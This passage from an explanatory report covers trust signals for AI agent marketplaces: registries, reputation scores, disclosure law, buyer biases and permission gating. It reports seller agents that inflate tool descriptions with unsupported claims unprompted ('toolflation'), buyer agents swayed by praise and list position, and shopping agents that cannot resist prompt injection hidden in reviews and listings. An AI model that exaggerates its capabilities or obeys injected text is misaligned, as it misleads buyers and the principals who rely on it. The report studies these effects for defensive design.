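One careless endorsement can therefore let in any number of fakes. Suppose the gatekeeper allows chains of two endorsements and endorses an agent that turns out to belong to an attacker. If that agent endorses 10,000 Sybils, they all qualify. In AgentValve, they would have to share the capacity of the gatekeeper's link to the attacker's agent.

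The proposal recommends short chains and lets the gatekeeper require that each chain pass through an established agent, known as an anchor. With a limit of two links and a required anchor, every fake would need its own endorsement from an anchor. Honest strangers would need one too, so the system would be less open to newcomers.

A gatekeeper can also deny a name, which blocks every chain through it even if others still endorse it. But the denial applies only to that name, so an attacker with two endorsed names for the same address can still use the other. Endorsements also stay with a name when it is transferred, so a fraudster can buy a name that others trust. The proposal recommends that important endorsements expire within 90 days, which limits how long a buyer can benefit from them.

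Neither AgentValve's results nor the rules of ERC-8107 show how such a system would perform in wide use. Standards in this area are still at an early stage. Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards made specifically for agents had reached final status.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Cost to newcomers | Cost to privacy | Cost to openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote and one record per principal | They need an identity document or company registration that the issuer accepts | The issuer learns who applies, although it need not learn which identifier they use | An authority decides who counts as a separate principal |
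| Stakes | They need money before their first job | Small, since an anonymous principal can pay | Anyone with enough money can join, but somebody has to judge disputes |
| AgentValve | They pay a non-refundable fee or depend on existing links | Links and payments are public | Anyone can register, but somebody chooses the starting agents |
| ERC-8107 | They need an endorsement from somebody already connected | Endorsements are public | Each gatekeeper can exclude whomever it likes |

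The loss of privacy in AgentValve could matter to a business. Anyone who knew the manufacturer's blockchain address could see which translators it paid, how much it paid them and how satisfied it was.

For the $380 payment, a moderate stake or a capacity limit could reasonably protect the manufacturer, even if the translator is anonymous. For the specifications, the required stake would be unaffordable, and a limit on payments would not prevent a leak. The manufacturer therefore has good reason to insist on a principal it can identify and sue before sharing them, even though this excludes some honest newcomers.

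## What a registry or dashboard should show

The manufacturer's agent can insist on an identifiable principal only if it can find out which agents have one. Companies, laboratories, chip makers and past customers each hold part of the evidence. A registry collects this evidence in a directory that programs can search, and a dashboard displays it to people. Both should contain the information a relying party needs to make its decisions.

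- Should it ask this agent for a quote? That depends on whether the agent does this kind of work well, so the buyer needs test results and feedback from paying customers.
- Should it send the specifications? The buyer needs to know who would answer for a leak, what the agent's software is able to do with a file, and whether it has leaked anything before.
- Can it rely on the agent's promises? An agent may offer a $1,000 guarantee that its principal never authorised, so the buyer needs to see the limits the principal has set.
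- Should it go ahead now? The agent may have changed since the last test, or its principal may have withdrawn its key an hour ago.

| Field | Who asserts it | How to check it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | An issuer that has checked the company | Verify the issuer's signature and have the agent sign a random number | On the credential's expiry date, or when the agent changes hands |
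| Version | The principal | Compare it with the hashes in a fresh attestation report | At the next update |
| Permissions | The principal | Check that the attestation report covers the list of tools and the network filter | When a tool or filter changes |
| Delegated limits | The principal | Verify the principal's signature on the delegation credential | On the date in the credential, or on withdrawal |
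| Test results | The laboratory | Verify its signature and compare the tested version with the current one | On the certificate's expiry date, or after a relevant change |
| Feedback backed by transactions | Past customers | Match each review to a payment | Gradually, and faster after a change of model |
| Incidents | The principal, customers or investigators | Read the evidence and the principal's reply | Never, but the entry should name the version that fixed the problem |
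| Current status and revocation | The registry and the issuers | Ask again just before the job starts | Within minutes if money or secrets are at stake |

Permissions and delegated limits are easy to confuse. The translation agent's software may be able to email anyone, although its principal has authorised it to write only to customers. The manufacturer needs to see the permissions to estimate how much harm a hijacked agent could do, and the limits to tell which agreements bind the company.

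Each field needs its own date. With a single "last updated" date for the whole page, a company that corrects its postal address today makes a test from March look recent. A registry can also compare fields automatically. If the tested version differs from the current one, it can print "previous version" next to the result, so buyers don't have to spot the difference themselves.

### Two draft schemas

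Two drafts show different ways to organise this information. Neither is a finished standard, and their inclusion here is not an endorsement.

The Agent Name Service, a project under LF Projects, builds agents' names on domains. Its specifications are still drafts, according to the project. *ANS v2* (2026), an Internet-Draft from April, requires only a domain, a version, at least one service address and a request for an identity certificate to register an agent. A principal that changes what an agent runs or can do must register it again under a new version number, although a principal that quietly swaps the model can ignore this rule. Optional extras can raise an agent's rating in a "trust index". For example, its identity score rises if it has a web certificate whose issuer checked the organisation as well as the domain.

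*ans registry*, a software repository of the domain-name seller GoDaddy, specifies the trust index, which rates agents on five dimensions: integrity, identity, solvency, behaviour and safety. Solvency is a useful addition because a verified company with no assets could not compensate the manufacturer for a leak.

GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* describes an index that would rely partly on live data. Independent services would track each agent's success rate, response time and appearance in malware databases. If attackers exploited an unknown flaw and the agent began to fail, its index score would drop before anyone revoked its certificate.

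*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes a tier and a separate score for agents that use a protocol called AGTP. Hood, of the company Nomotic, wrote the draft alone and submitted it independently, not through an IETF working group. He calls it an early working draft, and it expires on 30 December 2026.

The tier describes how the registry verified the agent's identity. For Tier 1, "Verified", the registrant proves control of a domain, has the agent's registration entered in a transparency log, or proves control of both a domain and a blockchain address. A Tier 2 registrant names an organisation without proving the connection. Tier 3 is for experiments and stays out of the public registry. An agent can qualify for Tier 1 with a log entry and a signed software package, without proof of domain control. "Verified" is too strong a label for such an agent, because this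 evidence may tell a buyer little about who runs it.

The score runs from 0 to 1 and summarises the agent's conduct and the evidence behind it. New agents should start between 0.4 and 0.6, which means there is too little evidence to judge them either way. Because tier and score are separate, a buyer can see when an agent has a verified identity but a bad record, such as a Tier 1 agent with a score of 0.3.

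Hood leaves the scoring formula to each issuer and compares issuers to credit bureaus, which keep their formulas secret. But a credit score mainly predicts whether somebody will repay a debt, so lenders can later check its accuracy. An agent's score mixes several qualities, and it is unclear what a score of 0.8 predicts.

Issuers can publish the components behind a score. In Hood's example, the overall score is 0.78, with 0.95 for the origin of the agent's identity, 0.80 for attestation, 0.70 for past behaviour and 0.85 for compliance. The average of these is 0.825, so the issuer must have used a different formula, and a buyer cannot tell which. The draft's standard components do not include test results, though issuers may add other components.

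The draft also recommends that a score be no more than 24 hours old when somebody relies on it for reading information, and no more than 30 seconds old for a purchase. But Hood allows issuers up to five minutes between updates for agents that handle transactions. A score updated every five minutes would be fresh enough for a purchase only 10% of the time. A recent timestamp doesn't make the evidence recent either, since an issuer can recalculate a score every few seconds from the same test in March.

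### One score against a profile

Suppose a registry rates agents from 0 to 1 on identity, tests and feedback, where 0.5 means no evidence, and shows buyers the average. Two translation agents get the same average.

| Agent | Identity | Tests | Feedback | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tejo | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Quill | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The agents Tejo and Quill suit different jobs. Tejo belongs to a registered company in Lisbon that has never had it tested. Quill did very well in an independent laboratory's tests of accuracy and leaks, but nobody knows who runs it.

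| Job | What matters most | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| A manual for a product already on sale, with hundreds of torque settings | Accuracy, since nothing in it is secret | Quill |
| A confidential two-page price list that a Portuguese-speaking employee can check | Somebody to sue if it leaks | Tejo |
| The manual with unpublished specifications | Accuracy, resistance to hidden instructions and somebody to sue | Neither |
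| A lunch menu | Price | Whichever is cheaper |

A buyer's agent that accepts any score above 0.75 would treat Tejo and Quill as equally suitable for all four jobs.

A different formula does not solve the problem. If the registry shows each agent's lowest rating instead of the average, both get 0.5, and the buyer rejects them even for the menu. If identity counts for 60% and tests and feedback for 20% each, Tejo gets 0.88 and Quill 0.68. That ranking is right for the price list but wrong for the manual of a product already on sale. Hood recommends letting a low rating for identity or attestation dominate the score, which would also rank Quill below Tejo for the job Quill does best. The right weights depend on the job, and the registry calculates the score without that information.

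There is still a good case for a single score. A person choosing among 40 translators will not read 40 profiles with eight fields each. A program that must choose within a fraction of a second can easily sort a list by one number. The issuer may also know better than a small manufacturer how much weight to give a leak test.

A score can also serve as a warning, as in GoDaddy's proposal, but averaging weakens the warning. If an agent has 0.9 on all five dimensions and its behaviour rating then drops to 0.1, the average falls only to 0.74, so a buyer with a threshold of 0.7 would keep using the agent.

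A reasonable compromise is for the registry to publish each agent's separate ratings and for each relying party to calculate a score for its own job. Before sharing its specifications, a manufacturer could require ratings of at least 0.9 for both identity and tests, then rank the remaining agents by price. For people in a hurry, a dashboard could offer a few ready-made scores, such as "confidential documents" and "public documents", with the separate ratings beside them.

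### What developers disclose now

A profile is useful only if there is information to put in it. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what developers had published about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. From 95 candidates, they kept general-purpose products that act with little supervision and either attract many users' attention or come from an important developer. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in public sources, and a second person checked every entry. They did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 4 of the 30 replied with substantive comments.

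Information about safety was much scarcer than information about products. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%), but they found none for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), of which there were eight per agent.

| What the developer published | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of its own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just on its underlying model | 4 |
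| Evidence of testing by a third party | 3 |

The agents with their own safety reports were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A report on the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent's tools, memory and permissions also affect whether it leaks a file.

These figures measure what companies publish, and a company may have tested its agent thoroughly but kept the results private. The sample also leaves out specialised products, such as a small company's translation agent, whose developers may disclose more or less. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had found the same pattern a year earlier, with ample information about capabilities but little about safety. The two editions used different criteria for choosing agents, so comparing them doesn't show whether disclosure has improved.

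### Why sellers keep quiet

In theory, buyers should not need a law to get this information. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that sellers who can prove their quality cheaply should all disclose it, because buyers will take nondisclosure as a sign of low quality.

Suppose a laboratory privately grades translation agents from 1 to 5, each grade is equally common, and buyers pay according to the grade they expect.

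1. If every agent keeps its grade secret, buyers expect the average, which is 3. Agents with a 4 or 5 can earn more by publishing their grades.
2. Only agents with a 1, 2 or 3 are still silent, so buyers now expect a 2 from a silent agent. Agents with a 3 publish.
3. The average among silent agents falls to 1.5, so agents with a 2 publish.
4. Only agents with a 1 stay silent, and buyers correctly assume the worst of them.

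The argument requires buyers to think several steps ahead. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this in a laboratory with 324 people. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, but could not lie about it. A receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for an accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a high one.

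Senders revealed about 95% of the 4s and 5s but hid most of the 2s. Receivers knew that senders almost never revealed a 1, but they guessed too high when they saw nothing because they underestimated how often senders revealed a 2 or a 3. This made hiding a 2 more profitable than revealing it.

Experience helped only when it came with direct feedback. Behaviour eventually matched the theory when players switched between the two roles and receivers learned the true number after every round. Switching roles without feedback made little difference. Towards the end of those sessions, the researchers also told players how often senders had revealed each number, but behaviour still did not fully match the theory.

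Jin and colleagues caution that these effects may be larger or smaller outside the laboratory. But translation buyers resemble the players who got no feedback, because they almost never learn how an agent that reports no score would have scored. If buyers assume that an agent with a blank field is probably average, the worst agents have a reason to leave it blank.

Sellers may stay silent for other reasons, some of which Jin and colleagues discuss in their survey of earlier theories. A seller may avoid testing its product so that it has no bad result to hide. It may also keep a good result private because, if it published that one, people would notice when it didn't publish a later, worse one. This second motive could be strong for developers of agents, who update their products so often.

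A registry can make missing test results easier to interpret. Laboratories could report every test they start, so that the registry can show whether an agent was never tested or was tested and had its result withheld. Hood's draft takes a step in this direction by separating a component that an issuer has no value for from one it does not calculate at all. A marketplace could also test a random sample of the agents that have no published results and publish what it finds under their names. This would give buyers something closer to the direct feedback that worked in the experiment.

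### Mandatory disclosure

A law can require sellers to fill in a field whether or not buyers would punish them for leaving it blank. For example, since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI.

The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July, left this duty unchanged. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), it did postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which had been due on the same day, to 2 December 2027. It also gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty, under Article 50(2), to mark their output in a machine-readable way.

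Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent that makes bookings, negotiates or buys things should disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it acts. If the provider cannot predict whether the agent will interact with people, the agent should identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. The exception for obvious cases applies only when there is almost no doubt that the agent is an AI. A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

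The instruction to name the principal could be very useful to people who deal with agents, but its legal basis is uncertain. Article 50, as printed in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and a court could read the article more narrowly than the guidelines do.

The law also does little to help the manufacturer's agent choose a translator. The Commission excludes calls between AI systems from Article 50's disclosure duty when the output is not meant to reach a person, so two agents can agree a sale without either identifying itself. It also lists automated translation tools among the systems that do not interact directly with people. The duty does apply if the translation agent emails the manufacturer's engineers to ask about a technical term. A registry entry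 would not fulfil it, because the engineers must be told clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI.

Even this modest rule requires more than most developers had documented. For 21 of the 30 agents they studied, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Business platforms generally left this disclosure to the companies that used them, but Article 50(1) places the duty on the provider.

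A wider law could require sellers to publish the results of safety tests. Lawmakers would first have to decide which tests count, and a poor choice would lead every developer to work towards the wrong ones. A more modest rule could require each seller to publish a result or state that it has none.

### The costs of openness

A registry that lists agents' versions and permissions can help attackers as well as buyers. If somebody discovers a flaw in version 2.3 of a popular agent, an attacker can search the registry for agents that run that version and can read outside web pages and send email. A buyer would use the same details to avoid those agents. Hiding these details gives limited protection, because a patient attacker can probe agents one by one, but it can give principals time to install a fix.

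Lists of incidents can put honest companies at a disadvantage. Suppose two translation companies each leak ten documents a year. One monitors its agent closely and reports eight leaks, while the other notices and reports only one. A buyer who compares the two counts will choose the careless company.

The AI Agent Index contains a possible example of this effect. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety entries, and it was among the eight agents with known incidents or security concerns. Moonshot AI's agent had information in only one entry and was not among those eight. Two products are too few to establish a pattern, but the absence of known incidents is weak evidence of safety when a company publishes almost nothing.

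A company will report its own incidents only if hiding them costs more. If a report costs it $500 in lost business and outsiders discover one hidden incident in five, exposure has to cost more than $2,500 for reporting to be cheaper. A registry can help by marking concealed incidents prominently and for a long time, and treating promptly reported ones much more mildly. It should also show how many jobs the agent has done, who discovered each incident and how long the fix took. An agent with eight leaks in 100,000 jobs, all found by the company and fixed within a day, would then look better than an agent with one leak in 200 jobs, found by a customer.

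For information that helps attackers, a registry can offer different levels of access.

- Anyone can see the principal, the test results, the current status and a summary of past incidents.
- An identified buyer about to hire the agent can also see its exact version, tools and relevant limits.
- Auditors and regulators can see weaknesses that the company has not yet fixed.

The AI Act has tiered access to its database of high-risk systems. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. This hides details from criminals, but also from the people whose asylum claims or police records the systems process. In a marketplace, an attacker could pose as a buyer, so the registry should record who looked up what and limit how many agents one buyer can inspect.

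The registry should also separate claims that a third party has checked from unchecked claims. Hood's draft requires software to visibly distinguish Tier 2 agents, whose organisation nobody has verified, from Tier 1 agents. A dashboard could extend this to the whole profile. For the translation agent, it might show: "8 fields: 4 checked by others, 2 stated only by the company, 1 out of date, 1 empty." The list of fields has to be the same for every agent, or sellers could raise their count of checked claims with trivial ones, such as a working email address.

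Such a count measures how much evidence there is, and the evidence may be unfavourable. If a laboratory finds that an agent leaked 30 of 200 documents, the agent's count of checked fields still rises. The dashboard therefore has to show the result next to the count.

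## How people and AI agents read trust signals

A note that a test result is out of date protects the manufacturer only if the buyer, human or AI, notices it and acts on it. Buyers can ignore or misread an accurate signal, or be swayed by a worthless one. In the earlier example of five candidates, checking for a certificate raised a buyer's chance of getting a good agent from 60% to 100%. If only one buyer in ten checks, the average chance is 64%, even though the certificate is perfectly accurate.

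### The company name in the address bar

Web browsers had this problem with extended validation (EV) certificates. An ordinary certificate shows that a website's operator controls its domain. To get an EV certificate, the operator must also prove its legal identity, which costs more and takes days or weeks. In return, browsers such as Chrome displayed the company's name and country beside the web address. A visitor to a perfect copy of a bank's website was supposed to notice that the bank's name was missing.

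In *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson, Shelton and colleagues at Google tested this on users of its Chrome browser. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the company name from a randomly chosen 1% of users and kept showing it to another 1%, with millions of installations in each group. The researchers compared how long people stayed on sites with EV certificates, how they left, and whether they submitted forms, downloaded files or let Chrome fill in their credit card details.

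None of these behaviours changed significantly. When Chrome offered to fill in a card number, people accepted 55.5% of the time with the company name showing and 55.9% without it. People who saw the name opened the panel with the site's security details more often (on 0.25% of page loads, compared with 0.02%), but they did little else there. They may have clicked the large label by accident. Visits to one of the 20 most popular EV sites fell slightly when the name was missing.

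The experiment used only genuine sites, so it imitates an attack with a flawless copy. A missing name might still arouse suspicion if the copy had an odd web address, although a survey of 1,180 Americans suggests that many people don't look at the address either. When shown a Google login page with a tinyurl.com address, 85% identified the site as Google. Thompson and colleagues tried seven ways of displaying the address, most of them meant to draw attention to the real domain, and found no significant difference in how comfortable people felt about logging in.

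Even people who read a company's name can misinterpret it. A security researcher obtained an EV certificate for "Stripe, Inc.", a company that shared the well-known payments firm's name but was registered in a different US state. In another survey, Thompson and colleagues showed 1,242 people a PayPal or HSBC login page with the right country code beside the company name, a wrong one or none. The code didn't significantly affect how comfortable people felt, and at most 8% of any group mentioned that it looked strange. Many said the padlock made them feel comfortable. A padlock shows that the connection is encrypted and that the site controls its domain, which is also true of a fraudster's site with an ordinary certificate.

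Safari had already replaced the company name in its EV label with green text, and Brave showed no EV label. Chrome and Firefox moved the name into the details panel later in 2019. Chrome had also dropped the word "Secure" beside its padlock, and a slide by Thompson and colleagues shows the padlock eventually disappearing.

Thompson and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt people when something looks wrong, because redesigned full-page warnings have stopped more people from continuing to a suspicious site. Similarly, if the laboratory tested an earlier version of the translation agent, a dashboard for agents could stop the order and ask a manager to confirm it. This would probably work better than removing a green badge, but the warning would have to be rare, or the manager would learn to dismiss it out of habit.

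### Badges, confidence and generated reviews

A badge can also fail by making people trust good and bad agents equally more. Suppose managers approve 70% of good agents and 40% of bad ones when they see no badge, and a "safety checked" badge that any agent can get raises these figures to 90% and 60%. Both approval rates have risen by 20 points, but the managers are no better at telling good agents from bad. A useful badge widens the gap between the two rates, so an experiment on badges has to include bad agents, including some that carry the badge.

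A confidence display needs a similar test, because it helps only if confidence is higher when the judgement is right. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) measured people's confidence and accuracy in telling real product reviews from fake ones. The study used 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and 25 fake ones generated by OpenAI's o1 model, which was told to vary the length and include occasional typos. A representative sample of 288 British adults judged all 50 reviews and gave their confidence in each answer.

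People correctly judged whether a review was real or fake 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance. They called 35.8% of the fake reviews fake, but also 34.2% of the real ones. If half of all reviews are fake, a review that a person calls fake therefore has only a 51% chance of being fake. People's average confidence was 67 out of 100, and more confident people were no more accurate.

Meng and colleagues gave the same reviews to seven leading models of early 2025, including o1, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. None was right more than about half the time, although their average confidence was 86. Together they caught only 9% of the fakes, and Grok-3 classified every review as real. Showing such a model's confidence beside each review on a dashboard would make the reviews look more reliable than they are.

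People tended to distrust glowing, flawless reviews, while the models tended to trust long ones. A forger could fool people with a slightly critical review and models with a longer one. The study used only 50 reviews from one product category and one generator, and newer models may detect fakes better or write more convincing ones. Either way, this is another reason to prefer reviews backed by payments.

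### How shopping agents respond to position and labels

An AI buyer has its own biases, even though it can read every certificate in full. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose one for a typical person. For each of eight product categories, they created 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also randomly assigned three labels: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and a notice that few items remained.

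The researchers fitted a model in which each product has a utility, *U*, and the chance that the agent chooses product *j* is:

P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / [exp(*U*₁) + … + exp(*U*₈)]

Moving a product from the bottom row to the top added 1.224 to *U* for Claude, 1.045 for GPT-4.1 and 0.344 for Gemini, which made it 3.4, 2.8 and 1.4 times as likely to sell. GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured the first column. The model implies that, given eight identical products, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left one 37% of the time and the bottom-right one 4%. An unbiased buyer would choose each 12.5% of the time.

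All three agents penalised the "Sponsored" label and rewarded the endorsement. The labels were assigned at random, and the agents had no way to tell an earned endorsement from an arbitrary one. Favouring endorsed products may be reasonable in a real shop, where a platform's pick might be a better product. Penalising "Sponsored" also gives sellers a reason to hide that they paid for placement.

Better models made fewer elementary mistakes. The latest ones in the study almost always followed a stated budget, brand or colour. When products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it 72% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. Position bias did not fade in the same way. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. Telling agents to ignore position had little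 effect, and the bias persisted when they received a plain data file instead of a web page.

Sellers can exploit such preferences. Allouah and colleagues had an AI seller rewrite one product's description using competitors' sales data. A single rewrite significantly increased the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer.

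### Praise and checkable facts

A rewritten description might contain useful new facts, so Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested facts and praise separately. Agents saw two tools whose descriptions differed in one respect. In one condition, a weather tool's description included a verifiable specification, "Forecast grid resolution 9 km". In another, it included praise that couldn't be checked, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". The main tests used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, and showed every pair in both orders.

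Four kinds of praise together made nano choose a tool 44 percentage points more often, and mini 43 points more often. A single superlative worked about as well as the specification. List order had a larger effect. When the descriptions were identical, both models picked the first tool about 72 points more often than the second. In an earlier, exploratory experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second tool instead, so a registry can't correct for order with one adjustment for every buyer.

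Neither model ever chose a tool that didn't cover the required region or language, however much praise it had. But when the tool's numeric limit was too small for the job, praise raised the share of wrong choices from 16% to 51% for nano and from 0% to 21% for mini. In one task involving a 300 MB file, nano chose a tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit in half the trials without praise and in 80% with it.

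Wang then put the limits in separate data fields. The table shows how often nano chose the tool that could do the job.

| How the limits appeared | No praise | Praise for the weaker tool |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary sentences | 84% | 49% |
| In separate fields | 88% | 75% |

The fields mainly reduced the effect of praise on nano, and they made little difference when there was no praise. Nano did best without praise, and removing the praise was the only change that helped mini.

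Labels and warnings were less reliable remedies. In exploratory tests, a "Sponsored" label made four of five models choose the heavily advertised tool less often, by 26 to 34 points, and hardly affected the fifth. A general warning that some tools came from commercial partners changed only Claude's choices, by 12 points. Wang's main results are provisional until independent raters confirm that the praise contains no factual claims. The results also come from small models choosing between two tools, and Wang added the breakdown by type of limit after seeing the data.

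False credentials are another way to persuade an agent. Wang found that adding invented statistics and endorsements to praise made almost no difference, perhaps because praise alone already worked in most trials. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) provides an open-source simulated market for testing fake credentials, psychological persuasion and prompt injection under strong and weak competition. The manufacturer could run similar tests on its own agent before giving it a budget.

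### Toolflation

A seller's agent can exaggerate without being asked to. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built two markets from real tools that collect data from Amazon and Instagram. Ten tools competed in each market to answer 360 questions, such as a product's price or an account's number of followers. The researchers had already run every tool on every product or account, so they knew which tools could answer each question.

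Each tool had a seller agent, which saw the tool's original description, the inputs the tool accepts, one real output, and every competitor's current description and sales. Its only goal was to get the tool selected more often in the next round. The instructions mentioned neither honesty nor exaggeration, unlike those in the earlier shopping simulation, where sellers invented product attributes under explicit pressure to win. Sellers could rewrite their descriptions before each of 19 rounds. The buyers were Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 5, and Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They saw only the descriptions.

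In all 20 combinations of platform, seller model and buyer, the final descriptions claimed more kinds of data than the originals. The researchers call this growth "toolflation". Under every seller model, some of the added claims were for data that the tool returned for fewer than half of the products or accounts. On Amazon, the average number of such claims per description rose from 0.4 to between 0.9 and 1.6 under Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and to 5.6 under Gemini 3.8 Flash.

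Under the first four models, buyers did about as well as before, and in 11 of 16 markets they did better. A fuller list of what each tool returned apparently helped them choose between capable tools. Under Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied the most successful descriptions until all the descriptions looked alike. Buyers' success on Amazon then fell from 89% to about 30%, barely above the 28% expected from choosing at random. On Instagram it fell from 77% to 40%. In a quarter to two fifths of cases, buyers chose tools that could answer almost nothing.

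The most capable tool can lose customers even when buyers are not much worse off. The most capable Amazon tool started with 63% of the choices. Its share rose to 70% when Claude Opus 5 wrote the listings, but fell to 47% when Grok 4.6 wrote them and to 11% when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. In seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform, the most capable tool's share fell by at least ten percentage points.

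Position clearly still affects newer models' choices when little else distinguishes the tools. In this experiment, they chose the first of ten tools 8% to 25% of the time when the descriptions differed, fairly close to the 10% expected without a position effect. When the descriptions became similar, they chose it 61% to 79% of the time. This experiment and the earlier studies of position differ too much to show how far newer models have improved.

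The Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when their instructions included one added sentence limiting their claims to what their tools return, but a real seller could leave that sentence out. Buyers in the experiment saw no prices, company names or past ratings, any of which might have helped them. Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms publish records of what each tool has returned. A marketplace could also compare sellers' claims with their tools' outputs, because in the markets that collapsed, unsupported claims rose sharply within the first three rewrites, before or just as buyers' success began to fall.

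### Separating checked facts from sales text

These results are a reason to keep the seller's words away from the model that makes the choice. The buyer's agent could combine a language model with ordinary code that works through the candidates as follows.

1. The code checks the signatures, dates and software versions behind each claim.
2. It copies the verified facts into typed fields, which accept only a particular kind of value, such as a date, a number with a fixed unit or a choice from a short list.
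3. It rejects every agent that fails one of the buyer's fixed requirements.
4. It shuffles the remaining agents and gives the model their fields, without names or descriptions.

The code in the third step can easily compare a 300 MB file with a 5 MB limit, and praise can't change the result. Shuffling stops a seller from profiting by always appearing first, though the model's position bias remains. If the buyer can reduce its preferences to a formula, the code can also make the final choice.

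Typed fields also limit prompt injection. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on shopping agents, including instructions hidden in reviews and sellers' listings, and found none that the agents could reliably resist. A number field cannot contain such instructions, but a company name can. Even a correctly verified name can mislead, as when one researcher obtained an EV certificate for a company called "Identity Verified". The model should therefore see "candidate 3" instead of the company's name, with a field confirming that an issuer has checked the company, while the code keeps the name for the contract.

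Nobody has tested this whole arrangement. Wang's experiment supports using fields and removing praise, but Wang assumed the fields were true and didn't test how a registry would verify them.

#### True facts that the seller has selected

Suppose a translation agent reports that it translated 96% of test passages correctly, that it has completed 300 paid jobs without a complaint, and that a registered company in Lisbon runs it. If code verifies all three facts, the agent looks like an excellent choice for translating a confidential manual.

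But the test passages came from restaurant menus, as did 290 of the 300 jobs. The agent also leaked 30 of 200 documents in a laboratory's leak test, and its principal left this result out. Separating facts from sales text has stopped the seller from controlling the wording, as intended, but the seller can still choose which facts the buyer sees. As a result, the buyer is about to send its specifications to an agent that leaks documents.

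The registry therefore has to choose the fields and, as with reputation scores, separate them by subject. The buyer's code would then find only ten jobs on technical manuals and no accuracy test on them. The leak test would appear as "not reported", and the code could reject any agent with that entry for confidential work but ignore the entry for a menu. The human players in the disclosure experiment were too generous about missing information, but a program can apply a sceptical rule every time.

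A fixed list will still omit things that matter. For example, the agent may be unable to read scanned pages, and the seller may disclose this only in the description. A second model that can't make purchases could read the description and answer specific questions with "yes", "no" or "not stated". The code would mark these answers as the seller's claims. An instruction hidden in the description might still change a "no" to a "yes", but it couldn't change a test result or place an order.

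## Using trust signals to decide what an agent may do

Once the buyer's code has verified the facts about a translator, it needs a rule for turning them into permissions. Gating means making an agent's permissions, spending limits or access depend on its trust signals. Let *q* be the probability that the agent behaves well, *B* the relying party's benefit if it does, and *L* the loss if it doesn't. On average, permitting an action pays if:

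*qB* > (1 − *q*)*L*

Suppose a translation agent behaves well in 98% of jobs, and using it for a short job saves the manufacturer $2 compared with the next best option. The expected benefit is 0.98 × $2 = $1.96. For a public leaflet, where bad work would cost $50 to fix, the expected loss is 0.02 × $50 = $1, so the manufacturer should use the agent. For a confidential price list, where a leak would cost $500, the same agent's expected loss is $10, so the manufacturer should not use it.

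Solving the inequality for *q* gives the threshold for each task:

*q* > *L*/(*B* + *L*)

This is 96.2% for the leaflet and 99.6% for the price list. To be 95% confident that an agent meets the higher threshold, the manufacturer would need to see about 750 similar jobs in a row without a failure. The jobs have to be similar because *q* also depends on the task, and an agent that translates leaflets accurately may still be careless with secrets.

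Safeguards can change the decision. If a network filter blocks nine leaks in ten, the expected loss on the price list falls from $10 to $1. The agent is then worth using if the filter costs less than 96 cents per job. An employee's time would usually cost more than that, so human approval makes sense only for jobs with a larger benefit. The rule assumes that the manufacturer can absorb an occasional loss, so a company that one leak could bankrupt should be stricter.

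### A gate step by step

The manufacturer could run its gate for translators as ordinary code.

1. The gate looks up which signals the task requires, verifies each one and checks its date.
2. It assigns the agent to the highest permission tier that the valid signals support.
3. It applies the tier's spending cap, which covers all the agent's unfinished jobs together.
4. If the job would exceed the cap, the gate requires an employee's approval or escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer has checked the work.
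5. While the agent works, monitoring software compares its actions with its permissions.
6. If something goes wrong, the gate moves the agent to a lower tier (demotion) or cancels its permissions altogether (revocation).

The tiers might look like this:

| Tier | Required signals | Permitted work | Cap on unfinished jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
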